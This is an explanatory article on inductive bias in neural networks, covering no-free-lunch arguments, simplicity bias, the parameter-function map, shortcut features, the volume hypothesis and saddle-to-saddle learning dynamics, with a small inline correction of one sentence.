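# Inductive Bias and Representation Learning: Why Neural Networks Learn Some Features More Easily Than Others

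## Inductive bias, features and how to tell which one a network uses

Inductive bias is whatever makes a training procedure favor one pattern over another that fits the training data equally well. Neural networks need one because more than one pattern almost always fits their training data. For example, photographs of cows in meadows fit both the rule "an animal of this shape is a cow" and the rule "grass means cow". A network trained on those photographs will learn one of these rules or some mixture of them. In representation learning, networks build their own internal descriptions of an input, and researchers study why some properties of the input enter those descriptions more easily than others.

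### How a network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the usual arrangement as layers of small processing units, with the weights setting the strength of the connections between them. In an image network, the first layers might respond to edges and the deeper ones to faces. These detectors emerge in training rather than being written by hand. The layout of units and connections is the network's architecture, and the numbers the units output for a given input are its activations.

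Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For classification the usual loss on one example is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. It is close to zero when $p$ is close to 1 and grows without limit as $p$ shrinks. Gradient descent works out how the loss would change with each weight and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

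$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla L(w)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\nabla L$ is its slope with respect to the weights, and $\eta$ is the step size, or learning rate. In practice, the slope is estimated from a small random batch of examples, and the step is repeated many thousands of times. The initial weights are also random. The random seed is a number that determines all these random choices, so two runs on the same data with different seeds can produce different functions.

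Large models are usually trained in stages. In pretraining, a network learns from a very large general dataset; a language model, for instance, learns to predict the next fragment of text. Fine-tuning continues training the resulting weights, which already encode a great deal, on a smaller set of examples for a particular task or style of answer. Both stages use the same arithmetic.

### Why every learner needs a bias

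The standard definition of inductive bias goes back to a 1980 report by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. As Gordon and desJardins quote it in their 1995 survey, a bias is "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than strict consistency with the examples. A learner with no bias in this sense could not predict anything.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows this by counting. Suppose an unknown function maps whole numbers from 0 to 18 to whole numbers in the same range, and the training data show that it sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. There are $19^{16}$ functions that agree with these observations, about 288 quintillion, and exactly $19^{15}$ of them send 0 to each of the 19 possible values. A learner that gives all of them equal weight has therefore learned nothing about where the function sends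 0. Most people would guess 0 because $f(x) = x$ fits the data, but the observations give no reason to prefer that function to the remainder of $x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$ after division by 19, which also fits and sends 0 to 9.

This is a "no free lunch" theorem. The best-known version, from Wolpert (1996), *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, concerns inputs outside the training set. If each prediction is scored simply as right or wrong, then for any two learners there are, loosely speaking, as many target functions on which the first does better as there are on which the second does. With two possible labels, every learner's accuracy on unseen inputs is 50% when averaged over all targets. Cross-validation holds back some data and picks the method that makes the fewest errors on them. "Anti-cross-validation" picks the method that makes the most errors, and over all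 possible targets it does just as well. But the result depends on the scoring rule. Wolpert also showed that under squared error, which penalizes large errors more than small ones, some learners do better than others with no assumption about the target.

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that a learner doesn't solve this problem by getting its bias from experience. If it notices which kinds of rule worked on earlier problems, each of those problems becomes one data point in a larger learning problem, and the same counting argument applies. In their toy model of evolution, each creature is hard-wired to compute one function, and a wrong answer kills it. After three days, every survivor has given the right answer for the inputs 4, 8 and 11. But if the first generation was a uniform sample of all possible functions, the survivors still do no better than chance on day four.

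A learning algorithm can succeed only if its starting assumptions suit the data. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) distinguish two forms these assumptions can take. A restriction bias rules out some functions altogether, as when a method can draw only straight lines between classes. A preference bias leaves many functions possible but favours some of them. Modern networks rely mostly on preference bias. As evidence, the paper cites a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in a standard image dataset with random ones. Ordinary networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, yet the same networks did well on new images when trained on the true labels. An architecture that can memorise noise can also represent a vast number of useless rules that fit the true labels, so some preference must steer training away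 from them.

### The compressibility reply

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that Wolpert's theorem averages uniformly over datasets that, unlike real data, consist almost entirely of noise. They are responding to the common argument that no free lunch means each kind of problem needs its own specially designed learner. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that produces a given output. Almost all random strings are incompressible by this measure, and fewer than one in a million has a program even 21 bits shorter than the string itself.

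Goldblum and colleagues measured how much real labels differ from random ones by using trained networks to compress them. Recording a label takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives it, and the total also includes the bits needed to write down the network itself. On most of the tabular datasets they tried, and on the photograph collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this total was well below the number of bits needed to list the labels directly, which would almost never happen with random labels.

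They then tested whether one bias could work for unrelated tasks. They took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, arranged the entries of each row as pixels in an image, and trained a small convolutional network on these images. The network performed well, even though its architecture is designed for photographs, where neighbouring pixels are related, and the position of entries in these tables has no meaning. Even with random weights, the language model GPT-2 produced simple repetitive sequences far more often than complicated ones. On this view, a flexible learner with a general bias towards simplicity can do well on many tasks without specialised design.

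A network built for images also worked on the tabular data, which seems to be enough evidence against the claim that "every task needs its own learner".

[Correction: the sentence just above is garbled and should read: "This is good evidence against the claim that every task needs its own learner, since the tables really did yield to a network built for pictures."]

A preference for simplicity is weaker as an explanation of why networks generalise. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the length of a description depends on the encoding, so changing the encoding can make a short hypothesis long. They also know of no theorem that ties the simplicity of an individual function to success on new data, although such theorems exist for small classes of functions. Ebtekar and colleagues go further, noting that any preference counts as a preference for simplicity under some encoding. These objections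 don't invalidate the measurements, which used ordinary encodings, but they do mean that the choice of encoding is part of the bias. Compressibility also doesn't settle whether a network will recognise cows by their shape or by the grass they stand on, because both rules may be compact.

### Two cues and one label

A training set contains six images, three of a red circle labeled A and three of a blue square labeled B. The test image is a red square.

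| Rule | Correct in training | Answer for a red square |
|---|---|---|
| A if red | 6 of 6 | A |
| A if circular | 6 of 6 | B |
| A only if red and circular | 6 of 6 | B |
| A if red or circular | 6 of 6 | A |

Colour and shape are both features, which are properties that one can compute from the input and that may help predict the label. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) represents a feature as a function from the input to a single number. For example, colour might be $+1$ for red and $-1$ for blue. A feature that the network's activations encode is an internal feature.

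Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the correct label in the training data. Here colour and shape both have a predictivity of 100%. If we add four more images, three like the originals and one a blue circle labelled A, colour's predictivity falls to 90% while shape's stays at 100%.

Availability is how easily a network can extract a feature, regardless of how well that feature predicts the label. A single pixel inside an object shows its colour, but shape requires comparing many pixels, so colour is probably more available. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term because predictivity alone could not explain which features networks used. In one of its experiments, each image held a circle and a square whose colours both carried information about the label, and a standard image network favoured the larger object even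 when the smaller one predicted the label better. Availability has no agreed formula, and in ordinary data it is hard to separate from predictivity. In measurements from *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a feature's availability rose with its correlation with the label.

If the designer wants the network to sort by shape, shape is the core feature and colour is a shortcut feature, which is easier to learn and works in training but may fail elsewhere. Which feature is core depends on the designer's purpose, so for someone sorting paint samples it would be colour.

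*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a plain three-layer network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The training images could be classified by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by location, since stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network learned location. It performed very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the objects were moved to other corners. Testing it on the moved objects is an out-of-distribution test, one whose inputs differ statistically from the training data. More images from the original distribution could not have revealed which rule the network used, because all three rules fit them.

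Reliance is how much a model's outputs depend on a feature. Researchers measure it by changing or removing that feature. Suppose a network has learned to label red circles A and blue squares B. If changing only a red circle's colour to blue switches the answer from A to B, the network relies on colour for that image. Testing it on a red square, where colour and shape conflict, is less informative. An answer of A shows that colour had more influence than shape, but shape may still have made B more likely, and researchers disagree about how much such conflict images reveal.

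Decodability is how accurately a simple classifier trained on the network's recorded activations can predict a feature. It doesn't show whether the network uses that feature. The classifier may recover shape perfectly even if the network's answers depend only on colour.

### Inductive bias and learned bias

A learned bias is a systematic preference measured in a trained model, whatever its cause. For example, a network that classifies hundreds of conflict images by colour has a learned bias towards colour. An inductive bias is a property of the training procedure, and we cannot infer it directly from the trained model.

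A network may classify images by colour rather than shape for either of two reasons. Colour and shape may have predicted the training labels equally well, and something about the architecture, the loss or the optimiser favoured colour. Or colour may have been the better predictor, for example because a tenth of the training images had colours that matched the label and shapes that did not. In that second case, even a learner with no bias towards colour could have come to rely on it.

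Geirhos and colleagues define inductive bias more broadly, including the training data as well as architecture, loss function and optimisation. The narrower sense, which excludes the data, is more useful for tracing causes because it lets us ask whether a preference came from the data or from the procedure. Pretraining blurs this distinction a little. Someone who fine-tunes a pretrained network on the six images starts from weights that may already favour colour. Those weights are part of the inductive bias for the fine-tuning stage, even though any such preference came from an earlier dataset.

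### What "simple" can mean

Many explanations of why one feature is more available than another appeal to simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn simple functions first or in preference to complex ones. Researchers have meant several things by "simple":

- Few linear pieces: the boundary between the classes needs few straight segments. Paren notes that these are hard to count outside toy datasets.
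- Low frequency: the output varies slowly as the input changes, like a wave with a long wavelength.
- Short description: a short program computes the function, which is the Kolmogorov sense.
- Low sensitivity: small changes to the input rarely alter the output much. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, warn that a function can score well here merely because all its outputs are small.
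- Few units: a small network suffices to compute the function.

Paren expects these measures to agree most of the time, except on carefully constructed functions. One such function takes a row of 20 bits and outputs 1 if ten chosen positions hold an odd number of ones. Its description is short because listing the ten positions specifies the rule completely, even though its full table of outputs has more than a million rows. But flipping any one of the ten bits flips the answer, so the function is as sensitive to those bits as it could be. Theorists have proved that rules of this kind, called parities, are hard to learn with gradient-based training, and in Paren's experiments they became harder to learn as the row of bits grew longer. A procedure that favoured short descriptions above all else would learn them quickly.

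## The functions a network favours before any training

A network's weights determine the function it computes, and many different settings of the weights give the same function. The parameter-function map assigns each setting the function it produces. Researchers can study this map without training the network by repeatedly drawing all the weights at random and recording the resulting function. If some functions appear far more often than others, the architecture has a bias that does not come from the data or gradient descent.

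### Random weights on seven bits

The approach comes from Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. They applied it to a network small enough for the same function to turn up twice. The network takes seven bits as input, passes them through two hidden layers of 40 units, and outputs one bit. There are $2^7 = 128$ possible inputs, so a function here is a list of 128 output bits. There are $2^{128}$ such lists, about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, and the network can express almost all of them. If each were equally likely, ten billion random draws would almost certainly give ten billion different functions.

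In the experiment the same functions kept coming back. When the researchers ranked them from most to least frequent, the function at rank $r$ had a probability close to

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{r \ln 2^{128}} \approx \frac{1}{89\,r}$$

This pattern is Zipf's law, which also describes how often words occur in a text. The most common function accounts for about 1% of all draws, and if the pattern holds down to the rarest function, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Drawing the weights from a different distribution barely changed the curve.

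The frequent functions all had short descriptions. Valle Pérez and colleagues had expected this from a bound in algorithmic information theory, the mathematics of program length:

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f)+b}$$

$P(f)$ is the probability that random weights compute the function $f$, and $\tilde{K}(f)$ is an estimate of its Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can calculate exactly. For the seven-bit network, the estimate was a Lempel-Ziv measure, which counts the new patterns a compression program finds as it scans the 128 outputs. The constant $a$ sets how steeply the upper bound on $P(f)$ falls as $\tilde{K}(f)$ increases, and $b$ sets the bound's overall height. Both depend on the map but not on $f$. With $a = 1$, increasing $\tilde{K}(f)$ by ten bits lowers the bound by a factor of $2^{10}$, or 1,024.

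The bound follows from a coding argument. An efficient code gives an outcome of probability $p$ a codeword of about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so frequent outcomes get short codewords. Anyone who knows the architecture could in principle compute the probability of every function, build such a code, and identify $f$ by its codeword. A function that random weights often produce must therefore have a short description, provided that the architecture itself has one. The bound does not prove that a bias exists, since a map that produced every function equally often would also satisfy it. It also sets only an upper limit on probability, so a function with a short description can still be rare.

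If the bias suits the data, it also limits the error on new examples. Let $P(S)$ be the probability that random weights label all $m$ training examples correctly, and suppose that training picks at random among the weight settings that do so. Then, with confidence $1-\delta$, the expected error $\epsilon$ satisfies

$$-\ln(1-\epsilon) \le \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(S)} + \ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1}$$

The more likely a network is to fit the training labels by chance, the lower the guaranteed upper bound on its error. For convolutional networks trained to sort 10,000 images into two groups, the bound was 13.4% on the handwritten digits of MNIST, where the measured error was 2.3%, and 48.5% on CIFAR-10, where the measured error was 32.0%. Guessing would give an error of 50%, so the CIFAR-10 bound is only slightly better than chance. Still, both bounds rose with the measured error as the researchers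 corrupted more of the labels.

### Weakening the bias

As long as every network prefers simple functions, it is hard to tell whether that preference or something else makes networks generalise. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, got round this by changing the activation function, the rule that each unit applies to the weighted sum of its inputs. Instead of the common ReLU, which passes positive numbers on unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, they used tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at $-1$ and $1$. The behaviour of a deep tanh network depends heavily on $\sigma_w$, the spread of the initial weights. When the spread is small, similar inputs produce similar outputs. When it is large, in what theorists call the chaotic regime, small differences between two inputs grow from layer to layer until the outputs are nearly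 unrelated.

Mingard and colleagues built ten-layer tanh networks for the same seven-bit problem, trained them on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. By the earlier counting argument, a function picked uniformly from the $2^{64}$ that fit such a training set would do no better than chance. Networks with $\sigma_w = 1$ generalised well on simple targets, while those with $\sigma_w = 8$, deep in the chaotic regime, did much worse and typically learned functions more complex than the target. Both did badly on very complex targets.

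The chaotic network still had a strong preference for simple functions. By the paper's estimate, the simplest ones were about $10^{25}$ times more probable than the average function. That was not enough, because the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. Multiplying this number by the probability of each function gives the chance of drawing any function of that complexity:

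$$P(K) \approx 2^K \times 2^{-aK} = 2^{(1-a)K}$$

If $a = 1$, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. If $a$ were 0.8, a level 100 bits higher would be $2^{20}$ (about a million) times more likely. Mingard (2025) puts $a$ at 1 for the ordered regime and below 1 for the chaotic one in his Oxford thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*.

Any one simple function is more probable than any one complex function, but there are vastly more complex functions. The popular summary that a random network "is biased towards simple functions" therefore doesn't mean, as readers easily assume, that the network will probably compute something simple. At $\sigma_w = 1$ the measured $P(K)$ was nearly flat. That is an enormous shift from picking functions uniformly, where almost every draw is complex, but it doesn't make a simple function the most likely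 outcome.

What training adds is a filter. A function that is wrong on a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs fits $m$ random training examples with probability of about $(1-\epsilon)^m$. With 64 examples, a function that is wrong on 2% of inputs survives about 27% of the time, and one that is wrong on 10% survives about once in 850. Mingard and colleagues multiplied this survival rate by $P(K)$ to predict how complex the learned functions would be:

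$$P(K \mid S) \propto P(K)\,\big\langle (1-\epsilon)^m \big\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote an average over the five most accurate functions at each level of complexity. The formula has no term for gradient descent, yet it matched the main trends in networks trained from 1,000 random starts, for simple and complex targets and for both values of $\sigma_w$.

That agreement matters because increasing $\sigma_w$ also changes the course of gradient descent, which could hurt generalisation by itself. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, larger $\sigma_w$ and greater depth again raised the test error and made the functions computed by random networks more complex. But those systems were too big for the researchers to calculate a prediction, so the explanation there rests on analogy with the seven-bit case.

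### Visual cues and their share of parameter space

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, extended the idea to features that people would recognise. As with the red circles and blue squares in the earlier example, the cues in their training sets varied together, so colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the label perfectly. The researchers then tested the networks on every combination of the cues. A plain feedforward network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all relied on colour far more than on any other cue. The convolutional network also made some use of size, then shape, then orientation. On photographs of faces, the order was ethnicity, then gender, then age. These orders changed little over ten random starts. When the researchers removed colour from the matched cues, size became the dominant cue.

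To explain the order, Scimeca and colleagues examined how much of parameter space each cue's solutions occupy. They first trained a convolutional network on images where only one cue predicted the label. Then they shifted its weights by a random amount, retrained it, and measured how large a shift changed the preferred cue. Networks shifted far from a colour solution still returned to colour, while those shifted away from other solutions gradually switched to colour. They also joined pairs of solutions by curved paths along which the training loss stayed near zero. Networks on the path from colour to orientation relied on colour almost to the end.

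The complexity of each cue was estimated by the size of the smallest convolutional network that could fit its labels with under 1% error. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, size 4,600 and shape 17,600. Orientation needed more than 273,000.

The ranking by network size matches the convolutional network's preferences. The ranking by basin (the region from which training leads to a given solution) almost matches, but puts the shape cue ahead of the size cue. More importantly, neither the shifts nor the paths sample weights at random. A basin's extent depends on the optimiser as well as the architecture, and distance from one solution is a rough guide to volume in a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions. The experiments are good evidence that networks prefer equally predictive cues in a stable order, but weaker evidence that parameter space explains that order.

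### Which components create the preference

Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Neural Redshift* that random networks' preference for simple functions comes from particular components and is not a general property of neural networks. They gave networks two inputs and random weights, evaluated each network on a grid of points, and treated the result as a greyscale picture. A smooth picture means a simple function. They measured simplicity by splitting the picture into waves and averaging the wave frequencies, weighted by strength. A second measure used polynomials instead of waves, a third used compressibility, and all three agreed closely.

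With ReLUs, almost every random network computed a smooth function, whatever its depth or the size of its weights. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, complexity rose steeply with both depth and weight size. This is partly because the activations scale differently. Multiplying all the inputs to a ReLU by ten multiplies its output by ten without changing its shape, but the same change turns a tanh's gentle slope into nearly a step. Residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output, lowered complexity to some of the lowest levels for every activation. Layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside each layer to a standard spread, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying internal signals together raised complexity, while adding more units per layer had no effect on it. The researchers also built a network with no preference among frequencies. Its random functions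 looked like white noise, and although gradient descent could train it, it was useless in practice.

Trained networks showed the same preference. Teney and colleagues tested them on a modular arithmetic task in which the correct answer flips back and forth as the sum of the inputs grows. A ReLU network generalised only on the version with the slowest flips, though it could fit the training data for the faster ones. Networks with other activations could solve every version after a multiplier in front of each activation was tuned to make the networks favour more complex functions. In another test, images showed a handwritten digit beside a coloured band, and both predicted the label. Networks with low multipliers relied on the colour. Reliance on the digit peaked at a medium multiplier and then fell, which suggests that learning the harder feature depends on matching the preferred complexity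 to the target, not just on raising it.

A follow-up paper, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), used an optimiser to design the activation function, which was represented as a line with about 50 movable points. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed activation, and an outer loop adjusted the activation to improve accuracy on held-out data. For image classification the gains were tiny, and a search that started from the ReLU ended near the GELU, a smooth variant already in wide use. Learned activations were clearly better when the task on the same images was regression, such as outputting a digit's value as a number. ReLUs therefore suit image classification rather than image data in general.

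Ordinary networks generally performed worse than decision trees on 16 tabular datasets. Learned activations closed this gap, though simple functions still worked better on some of the datasets. The method also worked on "grokking" tasks, arithmetic problems on which networks typically fit the training examples long before they generalise. On addition modulo 27, this delay almost vanished and training converged about ten times faster.

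In the shortcut experiment, each training image joined an MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph, and both predicted the label. A ReLU network used only the digit, and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. An activation designed for the photograph shifted reliance towards it. But the outer loop had found that activation using held-out images in which only the photograph predicted the label, so the design already included information about the photograph. With long enough training, the network also went back to relying mainly on the digit, the simpler feature. The experiment shows that changing the activation alone can change which feature a network uses.

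### From common to learned

Most of this applies to trained networks only if training tends to find functions that random weights commonly produce. "Commonly" has to be judged among functions that fit the data, because the networks that memorised random labels in the 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues had learned functions that random weights would practically never produce. To connect random weights to training, Valle Pérez and colleagues informally assumed that stochastic gradient descent (SGD, the usual batch-by-batch form) samples almost uniformly from the weight settings with zero training error.

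In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested whether training finds each function about as often as random sampling does. They trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network on one training set and counted how often each function appeared. They then estimated how often random sampling would give the same function, using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that random networks approach as their layers become infinitely wide. The two probabilities agreed well across several architectures, datasets and optimisers, although the optimiser and batch size made small but measurable differences. But because the sampling probabilities vary over hundreds of orders of magnitude, two methods can agree well on that scale and still differ in accuracy by a few percentage points.

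A "function" in this comparison is a list of yes-or-no labels for a fixed test set. If the test set held only red circles and blue squares, "A if red" and "A if circular" would produce the same list and count as one function. The agreement therefore provides no evidence about which of two perfectly matched features a network will use. The Gaussian process also poses a problem for studying representation learning. Mingard's thesis finds that optimisers approximate random sampling in wide networks, but that the approximation breaks down when networks start to learn internal features. The match is best where training least changes a network's internal description of its input.

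If trained networks find each function about as often as random sampling does, then any simplicity in the functions they find comes from the parameter space and not from the optimiser. But even a perfect match between the two probabilities would not show whether trained networks find simple functions.

A more direct test is to draw random weights until a network fits the training set, then measure how well it generalises. In 2022 Chiang and colleagues reported that such networks did about as well as trained ones, and they proposed the volume hypothesis. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) gives a version of this hypothesis in which relative volumes in parameter space are the main factor, apart from the loss, determining which networks gradient descent produces.

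Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the earlier comparison had put SGD at a disadvantage by using poor initial weights. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, randomly drawn networks averaged 82.8% on the test set, and SGD averaged 83.6% with the original initial weights. SGD reached 96.3% with standard initial weights. Wider networks helped SGD but hardly affected random sampling, which fits the finding in *Neural Redshift* that width doesn't change the complexity of random functions. The benefit of width must then come from the optimiser. Extra depth hurt both methods about equally, which Peleg and Hein attributed to the architecture.

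Random guessing quickly becomes impractical as the training set grows beyond sixteen images. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) used a method from statistical physics to study larger sets. A random walk through the weight settings steers away from combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. The strength of the steering needed to even out the visits gives an estimate of how many settings produce each combination. They applied the method to image classifiers with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either $+1$ or $-1$, and training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images. SGD's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew.

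This partly reconciles the studies, as expected from the filter $(1-\epsilon)^m$, since each added example removes more of the functions that fit by accident. But 600 images and two-valued weights are still far from ordinary practice. Extra data also removes only the functions it contradicts, so it doesn't settle the choice between perfectly matched features. Pakman and colleagues point out that generalising well depends on the test data as well as the training set.

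## The order in which gradient descent learns features

Gradient descent builds a function gradually, and what a network learns early reduces the error that drives later learning. Two features that predict the training labels equally well can therefore have unequal influence if the network learns one sooner. Theorists can calculate exactly how much sooner in one simple case, a two-layer network with no activation functions.

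### One direction at a time

A two-layer linear network multiplies its input by a weight matrix $U$ and then by a second matrix $V$. A single matrix could compute the same functions, but two layers learn them in a different order.

Take two uncorrelated inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each with a variance of 1. The targets are $y_1 = 4x_1$ and $y_2 = x_2$. In the simplest version, each input reaches its target through one hidden unit, so the network predicts $v_1u_1x_1$ for $y_1$ and $v_2u_2x_2$ for $y_2$. Half the average squared error is

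$$L = \tfrac12(4-u_1v_1)^2 + \tfrac12(1-u_2v_2)^2$$

Let $s$ be the value that a pair of weights should multiply to, which is 4 for the strong pair and 1 for the weak pair. With very small steps, gradient descent changes the weights in each pair at the rates

$$\frac{du}{dt} = v(s-uv), \qquad \frac{dv}{dt} = u(s-uv)$$

where $t$ is the number of steps times the learning rate. Each weight moves at a speed proportional to its partner, so small weights grow slowly at first and then faster. If both start at 0.01, the product $uv$ is negligible next to $s$, and each weight follows

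$$w(t) \approx 0.01\,e^{st}$$

The strong weights reach 1 at about $t = 1.15$, when $e^{4t} = 100$. By then the weak weights have grown only to about 0.03. The gap in the output is even wider because the output depends on the product of two weights. For the weak pair, that product is about 0.001, or 0.1% of its target.

Growth slows as each product approaches its target. The exact solution for $\sigma = uv$, which Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, derive along with its matrix version, is an S-shaped curve:

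$$\sigma(t) = \frac{s}{1+\left(\frac{s}{\sigma(0)}-1\right)e^{-2st}}$$

| | Strong pair ($s=4$) | Weak pair ($s=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| Share learned at $t = 1.15$ | 20% | 0.1% |
| Half learned at | $t = 1.32$ | $t = 4.61$ |
| 90% learned at | $t = 1.60$ | $t = 5.70$ |

So the network starts learning the strong pair rapidly at roughly $t = 1.15$, and it has nearly finished learning that pair before the weak pair makes any visible difference. The second layer causes this separation. With a single weight per input, the equation would be $dw/dt = s - w$, and the network would have learned about 68% of both targets by $t = 1.15$.

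In a larger network, the input-output correlation matrix, which is the average of $yx^\top$ over the training data, replaces the numbers 4 and 1. This matrix splits into directions that each pair an input pattern with an output pattern, and the strength of a direction is its singular value. Each direction follows its own S-shaped curve if the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance and the initial weights are aligned with the directions. Small random weights become aligned early in training.

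A direction's singular value increases with both how reliably the input pattern tracks the target and how large the pattern is. Doubling a cue's brightness doubles its unnormalized correlation with the label without making the cue more predictive. The singular value therefore depends on both predictivity and something close to availability.

The linear theory's account of learning in stages applies directly only to features that vary separately. If colour and shape always occur together and predict one label, they form a single direction, and a linear network learns both at once in proportion to their size.

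### Saddles and effective units

When every weight in the example is zero, the loss has no slope, because each weight's rate of change has its partner weight as a factor. This point is a saddle rather than a minimum, because a small move in the right direction lowers the loss. A network with small initial weights starts near this saddle and takes a long time to leave it.

In the example, the loss starts at about 8.5 and falls to about 0.5 as the network learns the strong pair. It then stays close to 0.5 until after $t = 3$ because the network is near another saddle, where the strong pair is correct and the weak pair is still almost zero. These flat stretches of the loss curve are called plateaus, and the time a network needs to escape one is proportional to $1/s$.

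*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends this picture to any layer that adds up the outputs of interchangeable units. These units may be hidden neurons, convolutional kernels (small filters that slide across an image), or the attention heads that move information between text positions in a transformer.

Their argument starts with a narrow network at a minimum of its loss. The network can be widened by adding a unit whose weights are all zero, or by duplicating an existing unit and dividing its output weight between the two copies. The wider network computes the same function, and the gradient of its loss is still zero. But the extra unit usually adds a direction in which the loss decreases, and when it does, the narrow network's minimum becomes a saddle point for the wider one.

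Two units with identical weights receive identical updates and so remain identical. A network with hundreds of units can therefore behave like one with only a few for a long time. When the initial weights are small, training tends to leave a saddle where the network has $h$ effective units, follow a path where it has $h+1$, and arrive at the next saddle.

In this theory, a function is "simple" if a network needs few effective units to represent it. For a linear network, the number of units is the function's rank, or number of independent directions. For a ReLU network, it is the number of kinks, where the function's slope changes. For convolutional and attention layers, it is the number of kernels or heads. Zhang and colleagues trained six types of two-layer network on tasks that needed two units, and all six paused at a one-unit solution before reaching a two-unit solution.

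The results about saddles and duplicate units also hold for deep networks. The account of how training moves between saddles is a heuristic argument for two particular kinds of two-layer network, and it has exceptions. For example, a tanh network starts out much like a linear one, with its units lined up, but tanh units of different sizes do not combine into one effective unit, so the later stages need not follow.

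In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) prove that along the fastest escape route from zero weights, the network's later layers are close to rank one, and get closer with depth. The first few layers can have a higher rank. The proof covers only this first escape, but they conjecture that the network then visits further saddles of increasing rank.

*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) examines which features the first units learn. While the weights are small, the units of a ReLU-like network hardly affect one another. The fastest-growing units turn towards the few directions in which a unit's output correlates most strongly with the label. These directions depend on the data, and adding units doesn't create more of them.

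More training does not always bring in more features. Tsoy and Konstantinov also studied data in which one class lies to the far left and far right and the other lies at the top and bottom, so that no straight line separates them. They proved that, on this data, the network's dependence on a few directions grows late in training. The proof relies on an assumption about how a four-unit network converges, which they checked by experiment. They suggest that features from the middle of training may transfer better to new tasks, and a small image experiment supported this.

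### Plateaus from the data and plateaus from the initial weights

The plateaus in the linear example come from the data's unequal singular values, 4 and 1. Every hidden unit grows along the stronger direction first, whatever its initial weights. If the singular values were equal, the network would learn both directions together.

Attention layers can pause for another reason. Their units multiply several of their own weights together, and growth then resembles the equation $dw/dt = w^2$, whose solution is

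$$w(t) = \frac{1}{\frac{1}{w(0)}-t}$$

Suppose one unit starts at 0.010 and another at 0.009. When the larger one reaches 1 at $t = 99$, the other has reached only about 0.08. Under exponential growth, the ratio between them would have stayed at 10 to 9. A tiny advantage in the random initial weights therefore lets one head grow while the rest remain near zero, and the next head grows only later.

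Zhang and colleagues separated the two causes with simulations of a linear network and a simplified attention layer. Making all the singular values equal removed every plateau except the first from the linear network, but the attention layer kept its plateaus. Adding units barely affected the linear network but shortened the plateaus in the attention layer, where more random draws put the largest starting values closer together.

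The two causes also produce different weights. Stages caused by the data give low-rank weights spread over all the units, while stages caused by the initial weights give a few units with large weights and many with weights near zero. The distinction between causes matters when explaining why a network prefers some features. In the attention layer, the random seed affects which head grows first and how long the plateau lasts, but the data still influence what that head learns.

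Larger random initial weights shortened the plateaus in both models. At intermediate sizes, the networks still learned roughly from simple to complex, but the plateaus were less visible. A smooth loss curve is therefore poor evidence that a network learned all its features at the same time.

### The kernel regime and spectral bias

At the other extreme is a very wide network with initial weights large enough that training can fit the data while hardly changing any one of them. The output is then almost a linear function of the changes in the weights:

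$$f(x;w) \approx f(x;w_0) + \nabla f(x;w_0)\cdot(w-w_0)$$

Training such a network amounts to predicting from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, the neural tangent kernel:

$$K(x,x') = \nabla f(x;w_0)\cdot\nabla f(x';w_0)$$

In the kernel, or "lazy", regime, two inputs count as similar if the same small changes to the weights would change both outputs. Bantzis and colleagues contrast this regime with "active" regimes, in which networks learn new internal features, and note that some functions can be learned only in an active regime.

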